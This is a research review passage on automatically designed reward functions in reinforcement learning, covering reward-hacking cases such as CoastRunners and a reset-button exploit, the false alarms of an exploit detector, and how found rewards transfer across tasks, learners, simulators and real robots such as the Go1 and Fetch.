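Asking for another attempt wasn't enough on its own, and in the key corridor the average was lower than with a single attempt. The diagnosis may help beyond what the list of common faults provides, but the differences between the last two rows are within the noise.

In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the models the full description and the list of faults from the start. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both tasks. Revision raised the average in five of the six combinations of model and task, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Opus 5 reached 91.1% on the key-and-door task and 84.2% in the corridor at its first attempt, so there was less left to fix.

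### False alarms

Automatic warnings about exploits can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues' system flagged reward hacking when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. This rule would catch an agent that walks in circles, but it would also flag one that is making useful progress and hasn't yet learned to finish.

Removing this detector raised success in the key corridor from 71% to 100% and did not hurt performance on the key-and-door task. Each result comes from only three runs, and scores in the corridor vary a lot, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Wang and colleagues think the detector's false alarms had prompted unnecessary revisions.

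The failure was more obvious in MuJoCo, where a half-cheetah has to run and a one-legged robot has to hop. These tasks have no success flag, so the system recorded a success rate of zero, even though average rewards for the half-cheetah were around 2,000. This mismatch triggered a reward-hacking warning in every round, and Claude responded by removing useful reward terms. The human-written rule was at fault because it treated a missing measurement as a failure.

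The researchers replaced the rule for these tasks with one that checks whether total reward is falling or has stopped improving. This eliminated the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the results. The hopping robot did better when they trained it for longer on its standard reward, scoring 882 compared with 525 for the original revision system with the same total number of episodes.

### The boat race

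Human-written reward functions have led to very similar exploits. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example, in which an agent learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The agent was supposed to finish the race as quickly as possible. According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, it instead found a lagoon with three targets and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored more points than it could have by completing the course normally.

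DeepMind (2020) describes a boat-racing agent's behavior as a failure of shaping. The agent received a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which changed the best policy from racing to going in circles. A potential-based bonus would have avoided the problem, because a boat that returns to its starting point earns no net bonus.

This reward has the same fault as the one that sent an agent walking in circles, although no language model was involved. Both repeatedly give reward for something that was only meant to be a step towards the goal. An outer loop that judged policies by whether they finished would have rejected both rewards if it had found a better candidate.

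HumanoidBench's reference rewards are also hand-written, but their exploits are harder to remove. A search that selects by these rewards will keep a flailing humanoid because it scores well. Replacing the human designer with a machine wouldn't fix this, and a more thorough search might find even stranger ways to score well.

### Comparing the two kinds fairly

These cases show that both kinds of reward can produce exploits, but not which kind does so more often. The boat race is famous because it is striking, and nobody knows how many ordinary hand-written rewards there are to compare it with. None of the studies discussed here counts exploits for both kinds of reward under the same conditions.

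Wang and colleagues come fairly close to a controlled comparison, because they used the same learner and the same number of full-training episodes for hand-written and machine-written rewards. But they measured success rather than exploits, and the revised rewards also used up to 1,500 extra episodes for short trials.

| Task | No shaping | Hand-written | Machine, first attempt | Machine, revised |
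|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 2.3% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Key corridor | 11.7% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Key, door and box | 0.1% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 24.3% |
| Lava | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

The first machine-designed rewards did much worse than the hand-written ones on two tasks and about the same on the other three. In the four-room task, every kind of shaping lowered the average, and hand-written shaping lowered it most. But a low success rate alone doesn't show that an agent found an exploit. The agent might have collected shaping reward without finishing the task, or it might not have learned anything.

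*RDA* includes ratings of how well policies trained under machine-designed and hand-written rewards followed instructions. However, GPT-4.1 gave those ratings, not people, and they don't measure whether the policies avoided exploits. BIRD's raters saw only policies trained under machine-designed rewards, so BIRD has no comparable rate for hand-written ones.

A fairer study could train policies under both kinds of reward with the same learners and budgets, then show clips of the trained agents to people who don't know which kind of reward each agent had. It would also need to record how many rewards each designer tried. For tasks with a clear end, the researchers could count an exploit whenever an agent fails but earns more of its own training reward than a typical successful attempt does. This count would work for rewards on any scale and separate agents that exploit a reward from agents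 that never learn. It would miss the flailing humanoids, whose exploit counts as success, so the study would still need human raters.

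## Whether a found reward works on other tasks and for other learners

If a reward is tuned to the task and learner used to select it, it should lose some of its advantage when either changes. Few studies test this directly. Many more report that a search method succeeded on many tasks, which does not show that a reward it found for one task works on another.

### Moving the method or moving the reward

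Eureka wrote rewards for 29 tasks, but it ran a new search for each one. Its results show that the method works on many tasks, but they don't show that any of its rewards would work on a task it wasn't selected on. Often the reward couldn't run on another task at all, because its code reads values that the other task doesn't have, such as the position of a drawer handle.

A method that can write rewards for many tasks is easy to confuse with a reward that works on many tasks. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, discusses reward-writing language models under the heading "Transfer", citing Eureka's success with many kinds of robot. Eureka is useful because it can write a new reward for each task with little effort, but it doesn't reuse a reward from one task on another.

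Sometimes the trained policy, rather than the reward function, is transferred to new tasks. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to split a task into steps and write a function Φ that measures progress. The reward is potential-based shaping with Φ as the potential, plus a bonus for success. The policy also receives its current step as input, always written as a verb and a noun, to help it generalise. GPT-4o writes a new Φ for every task, so if the trained policy succeeds on a new task, it is the policy that has generalised, not the reward function.

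*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses parts of rewards, but only within one task. A language model writes four to six modules, each a short function that rewards one aspect of the task, and the system combines up to five of them in a weighted sum. Half of each weight comes from the language model's judgment and half from how closely the module's value tracked performance during earlier training. Modules from successful rounds stay in a pool, so one from the second round can reappear in the seventh. If every reward in a round does much worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous pool.

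The search began with an empty pool for each of 17 tasks and used 81 training runs per task, close to the 80 that Liu and colleagues gave Eureka and RF-Agent. Its final reward scored 0.997 on the drawer task, compared with 0.701 for RF-Agent and 0.397 for Eureka. But the search had the best average on only six of the 17 tasks, and on the Shadow Hand it scored 11.75 to Eureka's 17.11.

Liu and colleagues also removed the pool of modules and had the model write whole rewards, as Eureka does. Average performance on three tasks fell to 73% of the full system's. Nearly all of the drop came from block stacking, where success fell from 0.313 to 0.085, while the score for taking the cap off a bottle didn't change. Nobody started a search on one task with the pool from another, though a module for closing fingers around a handle would be an obvious one to try.

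### Four needs and twelve numbers

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested one found reward on a task that the search had not used. Metoyer published the search protocol and the planned statistical tests before the search began, so nobody could choose the tests to suit the results.

The agents live in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. They learn with PPO from the task's own reward plus a second reward based on four needs. Each need responds to one kind of event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or toggling a door or box. A need h starts each episode at 0.5 and always stays between 0 and 1. At every step it changes to

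h′ = h + g − s × e

where e is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, s is the relief that the event brings, and g is the rate at which the need refills. The four needs combine into a drive, and the agent receives the amount by which the drive falls:

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

reward = V before the step − V after it

A reward is a list of twelve numbers: a weight, a relief and a refill rate for each of four needs. In the reward that the main search eventually selected, the need to pick something up has a weight of 0.632, a relief of 0.633 and a refill rate of 0. The first pickup takes the need from 0.5 to 0 and earns 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16. Later pickups in the same episode earn nothing because the need doesn't refill.

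The agent loses a little reward at each step as a need builds up again, and regains it by relieving the need. Over an episode, these losses and gains add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so with positive weights the total can never exceed the starting drive, which is 0.64 for this reward. The agent therefore can't keep accumulating reward by repeatedly dropping and picking up a key.

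### What the search scores were worth

Metoyer compared two ways of choosing the twelve numbers, trying 120 rewards with each. One was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which numbers to change together, run for 12 generations of ten rewards. The other drew rewards at random.

Metoyer used PPO to train agents under every reward on two tasks, three times per task, for 1,440 training runs. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In UnlockPickup, it must unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. Fitness was the average success rate over all of training (the area under the learning curve), so both fast learning and a high final success rate raised it. Metoyer then retrained the top three rewards from each method ten times per task with new random seeds, bringing the total to 1,560 runs.

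| Method | Fitness in the search | Fitness on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES (selected) | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search (selected) | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

In the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random finalist. On new seeds, every random finalist scored higher than every CMA-ES finalist. The CMA-ES scores may have fallen because lucky runs had inflated them during the search. But the random finalists also ranked first among 120 noisy scores, yet their scores rose. Alternatively, some sets of seeds may have been easier than others. All ten rewards in a generation shared the same seeds, and two of the three CMA-ES finalists came from the same generation, so one easy set could have raised both scores. Metoyer tested neither explanation.

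Random search may have kept up because only a few choices mattered much. Random rewards with a positive weight on toggling averaged 0.204, compared with 0.068 for those with a negative weight, and picking things up showed a similar gap. Rewards also did better if neither of those needs refilled. About one random reward in 16 gets all four choices right, so 120 draws should include seven or eight such rewards. In the hungry-thirsty world, by contrast, the exact size of the thirst penalty mattered a lot.

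### The key corridor

The held-out task was KeyCorridor, in which the key is in a side room behind a closed door and the object to pick up is behind a locked door. A fixed rule had excluded three other candidates as too easy or too hard. Metoyer trained 20 new agents per task under each of five rewards. The table gives the average success rate over training and, in brackets, the number of agents that had solved the task by the end.

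| Reward | KeyCorridor (held out) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Random-search winner | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Task reward only | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

On the held-out task, the winning reward from CMA-ES passed all three planned tests, which compared it with the task reward alone, the novelty bonus and the random-search winner. So a reward can keep much of its value on a task that wasn't used to select it.

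Fitness on the two selection tasks didn't show which reward would do better elsewhere. The planned tests found no advantage for the CMA-ES winner over the random-search winner, and the retraining scores had slightly favoured the random-search winner. Keeping only the reward with the highest retraining score would have discarded the CMA-ES winner, which transferred better.

The reward amounts suggest a reason. The amounts below are for the first event of each kind in an episode, calculated from the published weights and reliefs, ignoring refills.

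| First event | CMA-ES winner | Random-search winner |
|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Pickup | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Drop | 0.24 | −0.001 |
| Toggle | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Giving the largest reward for dropping an object makes sense in UnlockPickup and KeyCorridor, because the agent can carry only one object and has to put the key down before it can pick up the target. The agent never needs to drop the key in DoorKey, the only task on which the random-search winner had the higher average.

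This is only a guess, because the two rewards also weight pickups very differently. Among the random rewards, a positive weight on dropping was associated with lower fitness (0.105 against 0.171), and Metoyer considers the term's apparent benefit unsupported.

The hand-designed reward comes from Metoyer's earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026). It has needs for exploring, grasping and opening, and all of them refill. In KeyCorridor, only picking up the key counts as grasping, and only opening the locked door counts as opening. All 20 agents solved the task with this reward, compared with four under the CMA-ES winner. In UnlockPickup, where picking up any object or opening any door counts, only one agent succeeded, and the hand-designed reward averaged 0.073, compared with 0.349 for the CMA-ES winner.

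Metoyer suggests that the found reward gives its door bonus too early. The agent gets the bonus only for the first door of any kind, which in the corridor may well be the door to the side room, and then gets nothing for the locked door. The hand-designed reward keeps drawing the agent towards the locked door until it opens.

That explanation is untested, and the refilling needs could also be responsible. The choice of events is the more likely cause, because in *Satisfied, Not Solving* the needs did not help exploration once Metoyer had controlled for the rewards tied to specific events. If so, the hand-designed reward did better because a person had specified which door mattered, not because people set weights better than a search does.

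This is only one held-out task, and it involves keys and locked doors, as the selection tasks do. A harder test would use worlds that require a different sequence of actions.

### A button that empties every need

In the last part of the study, Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey under the CMA-ES winner and changed only MiniGrid's "done" action. This action normally does nothing in the task, but in the changed version it set all four needs to zero, so the first press could give a reward equal to the whole starting drive of 0.64. The search had never included such an action. Because this reward was positive, Metoyer predicted that learning would collapse.

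| | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average success over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Agents that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Reward from needs, per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Share of steps spent pressing, late in training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

The exploit raised the agents' reward from needs by only 0.045 per episode, since that reward was already close to its limit, and they lost most of the task reward. After one press of the button, three of the four needs are empty and never refill, so the key and the door give no reward for the rest of the episode. The reward had worked by leading the agent to the key and the door, but the button let the agent collect the same reward without going to either.

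Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected if they chose among their seven actions at random. Their overall behaviour stayed fairly close to random, whereas the behaviour of agents without the button had become far from random. The agents with the button also did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone, which averaged 0.286 on other seeds. This may be because the need for new views keeps refilling, so pressing the button continues to earn a small reward.

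A hand-designed reward had failed in much the same way. In the earlier study, agents learned to press a reset button that carried little penalty and stopped solving the task, even though solving it was the best policy under that reward. Both failures are expected under the third view, because the person and the search had each designed a reward without dealing with a reset button.

A reward of this form can discourage the agent from resetting, at least in theory. Suppose the need for dropping things has a weight of −1, no relief and no refill. It then stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does in ordinary play, and doesn't affect the reward. But a reset would empty it and lower the reward by 0.25. That is more than the reset adds through pickups and doors if their weights add up to less than 1 and the weight on new views is zero. A search without a reset would keep such a need only by luck, as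 with the penalty for moving the tray in the earlier cup example.

The random-search winner has a weak form of this protection, because its weight on dropping is slightly negative and its other weights are smaller. By the same formula, its first reset would give a reward of about 0.17 instead of 0.64. Metoyer tested only the CMA-ES winner, so nobody knows whether the difference would have helped. Metoyer recommends a selection environment that includes foreseeable exploits and tasks that differ more in structure.

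### Curiosity programs that moved further

The widest transfer between tasks comes from a search for curiosity rewards rather than task rewards. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for programs that reward an agent for exploring. Each program can contain up to seven operations, including small neural networks that keep learning as the agent learns. Removing duplicates and programs that couldn't work left about 52,000 programs.

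The search took place in one grid world, where an agent sees an image of a room and can turn or move forward. Fitness was the number of different squares the agent visited in 2,500 steps. A simple model predicted each program's performance from its operations, and the search tried the most promising programs first. It tested 26,000 programs in 13 days of processor time.

The best program uses five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows it, and rewards the agent when the prediction changes a lot from one state to the next. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of this one. The other three were variants of a program so complex that Alet and colleagues struggled to understand it. They knew of no earlier proposal for either idea, and conjectured that the first had seemed too simple to work and the second was too complicated for people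 to invent.

Alet and colleagues then tried the 2,000 best programs on two standard control tasks, landing a spacecraft and swinging up the Acrobot arm. In these tasks the agents received numbers instead of images, and their lifetimes were 15 to 20 times longer. More than 90% of the programs that had done significantly well in the grid world also did well on each task. The team then tested the top 16 programs on two simulated bodies, an ant and a hopper, for 500,000 steps. The table gives ranges of one standard deviation around the average reward per episode.

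| Source of the curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants or random noise | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs from the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Three published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The found programs clearly beat the constants and noise, and did about as well as methods researchers had designed by hand. With only two training runs per program, a modest difference in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

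These programs could transfer to such different tasks because they contain nothing specific to any one task. They refer only to states and actions, and the system builds networks of the right shape for each environment. The agent also receives the environment's own reward, combined with the curiosity reward by a formula that favours curiosity almost entirely at first and gives the environment's reward more weight over the agent's lifetime. Alet and colleagues selected that formula on the spacecraft task, so only the other three tasks were new to the whole system.

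A Eureka reward for opening a drawer has to specify the goal as well as encourage exploration. The method that transferred successfully here was a general way of exploring, which doesn't show that rewards that refer to handles and fingertips would also transfer. Metoyer's found reward falls between these two kinds, since it refers to keys and doors only through generic events such as picking something up.

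### The same reward for a different learner

Alet and colleagues changed the task but trained every agent with PPO. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) instead kept the task and changed the agent.

Their reward is a neural network that takes as input everything that has happened in an agent's life so far, across many episodes. The method adjusts this network step by step rather than trying out complete rewards. At each step, it calculates how a small change to the network would alter the agent's next five policy updates, then changes the network in the direction that should raise the agent's lifetime score. Training took 200,000 steps, each averaged over 64 lives. Every life begins with a new, untrained agent, so only the reward carries knowledge from one life to the next.

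The world that Zheng and colleagues used for the transfer tests is a small room with three objects, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one. Each life lasts 50 episodes. Object A is worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0 and C from 0 to 0.5, with new values for each life. Always choosing C earns 0.25 per episode on average, while an agent that knows whether A or C is better can earn about 0.40, so the agent benefits from trying both early on. The learned reward came to encourage visiting A and C in the first episodes and then returning to the better one, and it always discouraged B.

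The researchers then gave the finished reward to agents that differed from those used to develop it. They swapped left with right and up with down for some agents, and let others also move diagonally. A third group learned by Q-learning, whereas the original agents had used actor-critic, a different kind of algorithm. The reward still helped all of them learn.

Two methods that transfer a trained policy instead of a reward did poorly when the directional controls were swapped, because their policies had learned which way each button moves the agent. The learned reward depends on where the agent ends up, so swapping the controls doesn't affect it. But with the original controls, one of the policy methods did better than the learned reward, because its agents could find their way around from the start.

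Zheng and colleagues describe this as generalising to changes in the environment's dynamics, but only the effects of the agent's actions changed. The room, the objects and the range of values stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test a new task.

Zheng and colleagues' result is compatible with Booth and colleagues' finding that a change of algorithm or discount factor almost completely reshuffles the ranking of rewards. Booth and colleagues asked whether the best reward for one learner is still the best for another, while Zheng and colleagues asked whether a reward still helps. A reward can fall a long way down the ranking and still be better than nothing. Zheng and colleagues' reward may also be unusually robust because it responds to what each agent has already tried.

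### The same learner later in training

The best reward may also change as the learner improves. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, studied this on the drawer task with three candidate rewards. One rewards general progress, another stays closer to the real goal, and the third is an alternative for later training. At several points in training, they copied the policy, trained each copy briefly under a different reward, and compared the results.

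At the earliest point, the comparison was unreliable however long Wu and colleagues trained the copies. At the next, the same reward won every time if the extra training was long enough. At the third, one reward reliably won in short trials and another in the longest trials. At the last point, when the policy was most competent, none of the comparisons met the researchers' standard of reliability. Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons become informative once the policy is competent, but the results from the last two points don't fit this conclusion neatly.

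They also trained policies on the progress reward for a short warm-up, then switched to the goal-based one. The table gives averages over eight runs.

| Training | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up, then switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long, then switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |

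A reward that is nearly useless by itself may still be a good way to start training. When Wu and colleagues used the progress reward throughout, peak success reached only 0.013 in five runs. But the evidence that it helps as a short warm-up is weak. The warm-up had the higher peak in only five of the eight paired runs, and its difference from using the goal-based reward throughout could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). Extra training alone closed most of the gap in peak success, but not in final success.

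The effect of the same schedule varied widely between sets of rewards written by language models. Switching raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. It made no difference on a ball-balancing task, where every schedule reached the maximum score, or on a cube-stacking task, where every schedule failed.

If this effect is real, outer loops like Eureka's can reject rewards that would be excellent for a policy that already has some skill, because they train every policy from scratch and discard any reward that an untrained policy can't learn from. Eureka's pen-spinning reward is a likely example, since it produced spinning only in a policy that could already turn the pen.

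## Whether a found reward works in other simulators and on real robots

Most of the searches discussed so far tested their rewards in a single simulator. Real robots are the hardest test of whether those rewards still work under different physics, but few studies have compared policies from machine-designed and human-written rewards on hardware.

### What changes between a simulator and a robot

Simulators calculate contact forces with simplified rules. Each surface has one number for friction and another for bounciness, and two simulators can calculate different forces from the same numbers. Nobody knows these values exactly for a real floor, and they change from tile to carpet. Simulators also usually leave out the lag and overheating of real motors, some of which cut out when they draw too much power. Real sensors add noise and delay.

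A policy can therefore learn a motion that works only because of a simulator's simplifications, and selection can make this more likely. In the earlier cup example, a penalty for moving the tray made no difference during selection because the tray couldn't move. But a penalty for straining the motors lowers fitness, because straining can make a simulated robot faster without any drawback, so the outer loop keeps a reward that lacks the penalty.

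Researchers can test a found reward in a new setting by training a new policy there with the same reward code. More often, they train the policy in simulation and move only the policy to the robot. The robot then never calculates the reward, and its performance also depends on other parts of the training, such as domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical values so that the policy can't rely on any one value.

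### Eureka's second simulator

Ma and colleagues ran a new Eureka search for the humanoid task in MuJoCo, with a result of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official human reward. They didn't try any reward that Eureka had found in Isaac Gym, so this result doesn't test whether a reward transfers between simulators.

The Isaac Gym code couldn't have run in MuJoCo unchanged, because it reads named variables, while the MuJoCo task supplies a single list of 376 numbers with a comment explaining each one. The prompt stayed the same except for a tip about which numerical library to use, so the result is good evidence that the search method works in a second simulator.

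Testing the reward itself would have taken less compute than running another search. Someone could have rewritten an Isaac Gym reward, such as the one based on forward speed and torso height, using MuJoCo's variables, then trained a few policies with it.

### A safety instruction in the prompt

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to real robots. The main task was to make a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, run forward at 2 metres per second. GPT-4 wrote the rewards, and the search selected among them in simulation by how closely the robot kept to that speed.

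The researchers added a safety instruction to the task description. It tells GPT-4 that the policy will run on a real robot and should be "as steady and stable as possible". It also asks for a torso height of about 0.34 metres, a level body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. The winning reward multiplies five scores:

e^(−|v − 2|) × e^(−5|h − 0.34|) × e^(−5t) × L × e^(−0.1c)

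Here v is forward speed, h is torso height, t measures tilt, and c is how much the motor commands have changed since the last step. L is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise.

Claude's Ant reward, described earlier, also multiplied speed by posture, and a robot could score higher under it by standing still than by stumbling forward. This reward has the same problem to a lesser degree. A robot that stands perfectly still and level gets e^(−2), or about 0.14, out of a maximum of 1. If everything else is perfect, a robot running at full speed gets about 0.18 with its body tilted by 20 degrees, but only 0.08 at 30 degrees, which is less than it would get by standing still.

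Without the safety instruction, GPT-4's final reward had a term for speed and small penalties for jerky commands and body rotation, but no term for height, tilt or joint limits. Ma and colleagues compared the two rewards without domain randomisation.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 | 0 |

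The reward that did better in simulation did not work on the real robot. The simulated robot trained with it dragged its hip and three of its feet along the ground, and the real robot fell forward at the starting line. A search that selected rewards by simulated speed would have picked this one.

Only the reward differs between these two rows, so this is unusually clear evidence that the reward can determine whether a policy transfers. But GPT-4 wrote both rewards, and the comparison covers just one reward from each prompt.

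People wrote the safety instruction, and four of the reward's five terms correspond to requests in it, although Ma and colleagues describe the process as free of human supervision. The human-written reward for the same task has 12 terms, which also cover height, tilt, joint limits and changes in the commands. This fits the view that machines mostly reweight and reshape what people already know to reward.

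### Setting the range of physics

The next step is to choose a range of physics values wide enough that the policy doesn't depend on the simulator's own values, but not so wide that the task becomes impossible to learn.

DrEureka starts with the policy trained using the winning reward and no randomisation. It changes one physical parameter at a time, leaves the rest at their defaults, and checks whether the policy still meets a set standard. The lowest and highest values that pass become the limits for that parameter. Given these limits, GPT-4 chooses which parameters to vary and a range for each. It does this 16 times independently. The table shows some of the limits for the running task and the ranges in one of GPT-4's designs.

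| Parameter | Range tested | Limits found | Range GPT-4 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 is normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Speed added by a push (m/s) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

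The limits depend on the reward, because a reward that produces a steadier gait lets the policy work under a wider range of physics. They also aren't very precise. A friction of 0 passed, although no robot can run on a frictionless floor, so either the standard was lenient or the simulated ground still supplied some friction. Testing one parameter at a time also can't show whether the policy would work with several extreme values at once.

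Even rough limits helped a great deal. When GPT-4 chose ranges without seeing the limits, 15 of the 16 policies were too jerky to run safely, and many immediately triggered the robot's power cut-off.

### How much the reward contributed

Ma and colleagues used the winning reward to train new policies with each of GPT-4's 16 randomisation designs, then tested all the policies on a 5-metre indoor track. They compared these policies with one from an existing set-up in which humans had designed both the reward and the randomisation.

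| Reward | Randomised physics | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human's ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 | Human's ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4 | Full limits | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

The best policy was 39% faster than the human baseline, but the researchers identified it by running all 16 designs on the same track. The average policy was 26% faster, which is a better guide to what a user would get from one design. Ma and colleagues also tested the best policy on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet. Across the different surfaces, they report that it was 34% faster and went 20% farther than the baseline.

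Most of this advantage seems to come from the randomisation. With the human's randomisation ranges, GPT-4's reward produced a speed of 1.35, almost the same as the human reward's 1.32. With GPT-4's own ranges, the speed rose to 1.66. The human reward was not tested with GPT-4's ranges, so it is unclear whether those ranges would help any reward or only the one they were built around.

Even the comparison between 1.35 and 1.32 doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reward, because the human set-up trains one policy for many speeds and uses a curriculum that gradually raises the target speed. In simulation, Ma and colleagues found that policies trained with the human reward made little progress without this curriculum, while GPT-4's reward worked with a fixed target speed.

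The human-written reward may have needed its curriculum because its speed term gives a slow robot almost nothing. When the target is 2 metres per second, the term is proportional to e^(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is the robot's speed. A robot standing still gets about a ten-millionth of the maximum, and one moving at 1 metre per second gets less than 2%, so an untrained robot would gain almost no reward by speeding up a little. GPT-4's speed term gives 14% and 37% of its maximum at those speeds. In this case the machine-designed reward was easier to learn from, although the two rewards led to similar speeds on the robot once the human one had its curriculum.

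Choosing among the 16 designs is a separate problem. The policies train under different physics, so their simulated scores aren't comparable, and DrEureka has no way to predict which one will work best on the robot. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) suggests that this prediction is hard even when all the policies take the same simulated test. When its researchers ranked walking policies in two kinds of simulated trial, both rankings had a correlation below 0.25 with the ranking on the real robot.

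### Turning a cube and walking on a ball

In DrEureka's second comparison, a robot hand with 16 joints had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. The policy received the joint positions but no information about the cube. With the human set-up, the hand turned the cube by 3.24 radians on average, a little over half a turn. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians, and the best one reached 9.39. That best result is about 2.9 times the human set-up's average, or 190% more, though the paper's introduction describes it as nearly 300% more.

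The average DrEureka policy was also less safe, dropping the cube after 16.3 seconds, while the human policy held it for the full 20. As in the running task, the two policies were trained with different rewards and different randomisation.

Because of a known fault, the simulator sometimes reports extremely high turning speeds, so the prompt specified only about 0.25 radians per second, enough to turn the cube 5 radians in 20 seconds. The human reward stops increasing at that speed. GPT-4's reward keeps rising but levels off at 1.25, five times its value at the requested speed. This limit prevents a false reading from earning an enormous reward, but turning faster than requested still earns more until the limit is reached. This may help explain the extra rotation, though Ma and colleagues say the reward doesn't explicitly encourage higher speeds.

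They also trained the Go1 to balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task with no earlier human-designed reward. Isaac Gym could simulate only a rigid ball, so they told GPT-4 in the randomisation prompt that the real one was soft and bouncy. In the lab, the robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation with varied physics and pushes. A person held a leash level with the robot's body to keep it within a safe area without lifting it. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot stayed on the ball for more than four minutes.

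The reward for this task is simpler than you would expect from the names of its terms. It has a height term and a term for keeping the feet near the top of the ball, but it divides the distances by 7 and 5 before taking the exponential. Moving a foot from 10 to 40 centimetres away lowers the foot term by only about 6%. Both terms are close to constant while the robot is on the ball, so the reward mostly encourages it to stay up and avoid large or jerky movements, which was enough for this task.

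### AutoRL in unfamiliar buildings

Rewards found by evolutionary search were used on real robots before rewards written by language models were. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained a wheeled robot to reach a nearby point or follow a long path while avoiding obstacles. They trained it in one simulated space of 23 by 18 metres with no moving obstacles. AutoRL searched for the reward weights over 1,000 trials, scoring each one by task completion. It then kept the best reward fixed and tuned the size of the neural networks.

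The researchers tested the policies in three simulated buildings that were new to them. The buildings were based on real office floor plans, and the largest was 134 by 93 metres.

| Task | AutoRL | Hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Following a path | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| Reaching a nearby point | 89% | 86.5% |

The gap on the second task had been much larger in training, where AutoRL reached the target 90% of the time and the hand-tuned policy 54%. It may have narrowed partly because the tests allowed more time. The hand-tuned policy kept switching between driving forwards and backwards, which made the robot twirl along a longer route. Reversing also made collisions more likely, because the robot's laser sensor didn't cover the area behind it.

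A person would probably not choose the weights that AutoRL found for reaching a point. Arriving adds 16.1, but a collision subtracts only 0.12. At every step, the robot also gets 0.67 for each metre between it and the nearest obstacle, so staying half a metre away for one step adds almost three times as much as a collision subtracts. If a collision also ends the episode, the robot loses its chance of the reward for arriving, so a separate penalty may hardly matter. For following a path, however, AutoRL found a collision penalty of 34.2.

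Chiang and colleagues then ran the AutoRL policies on a real Fetch robot without further tuning. The robot followed an 80-metre path three times without a collision, and it got through a corridor only 0.3 metres wider than itself in all four attempts. It turned more than in simulation, probably because of the delay between sensing and acting. The only failures the researchers saw involved obstacles below the laser's field of view, such as people's feet.

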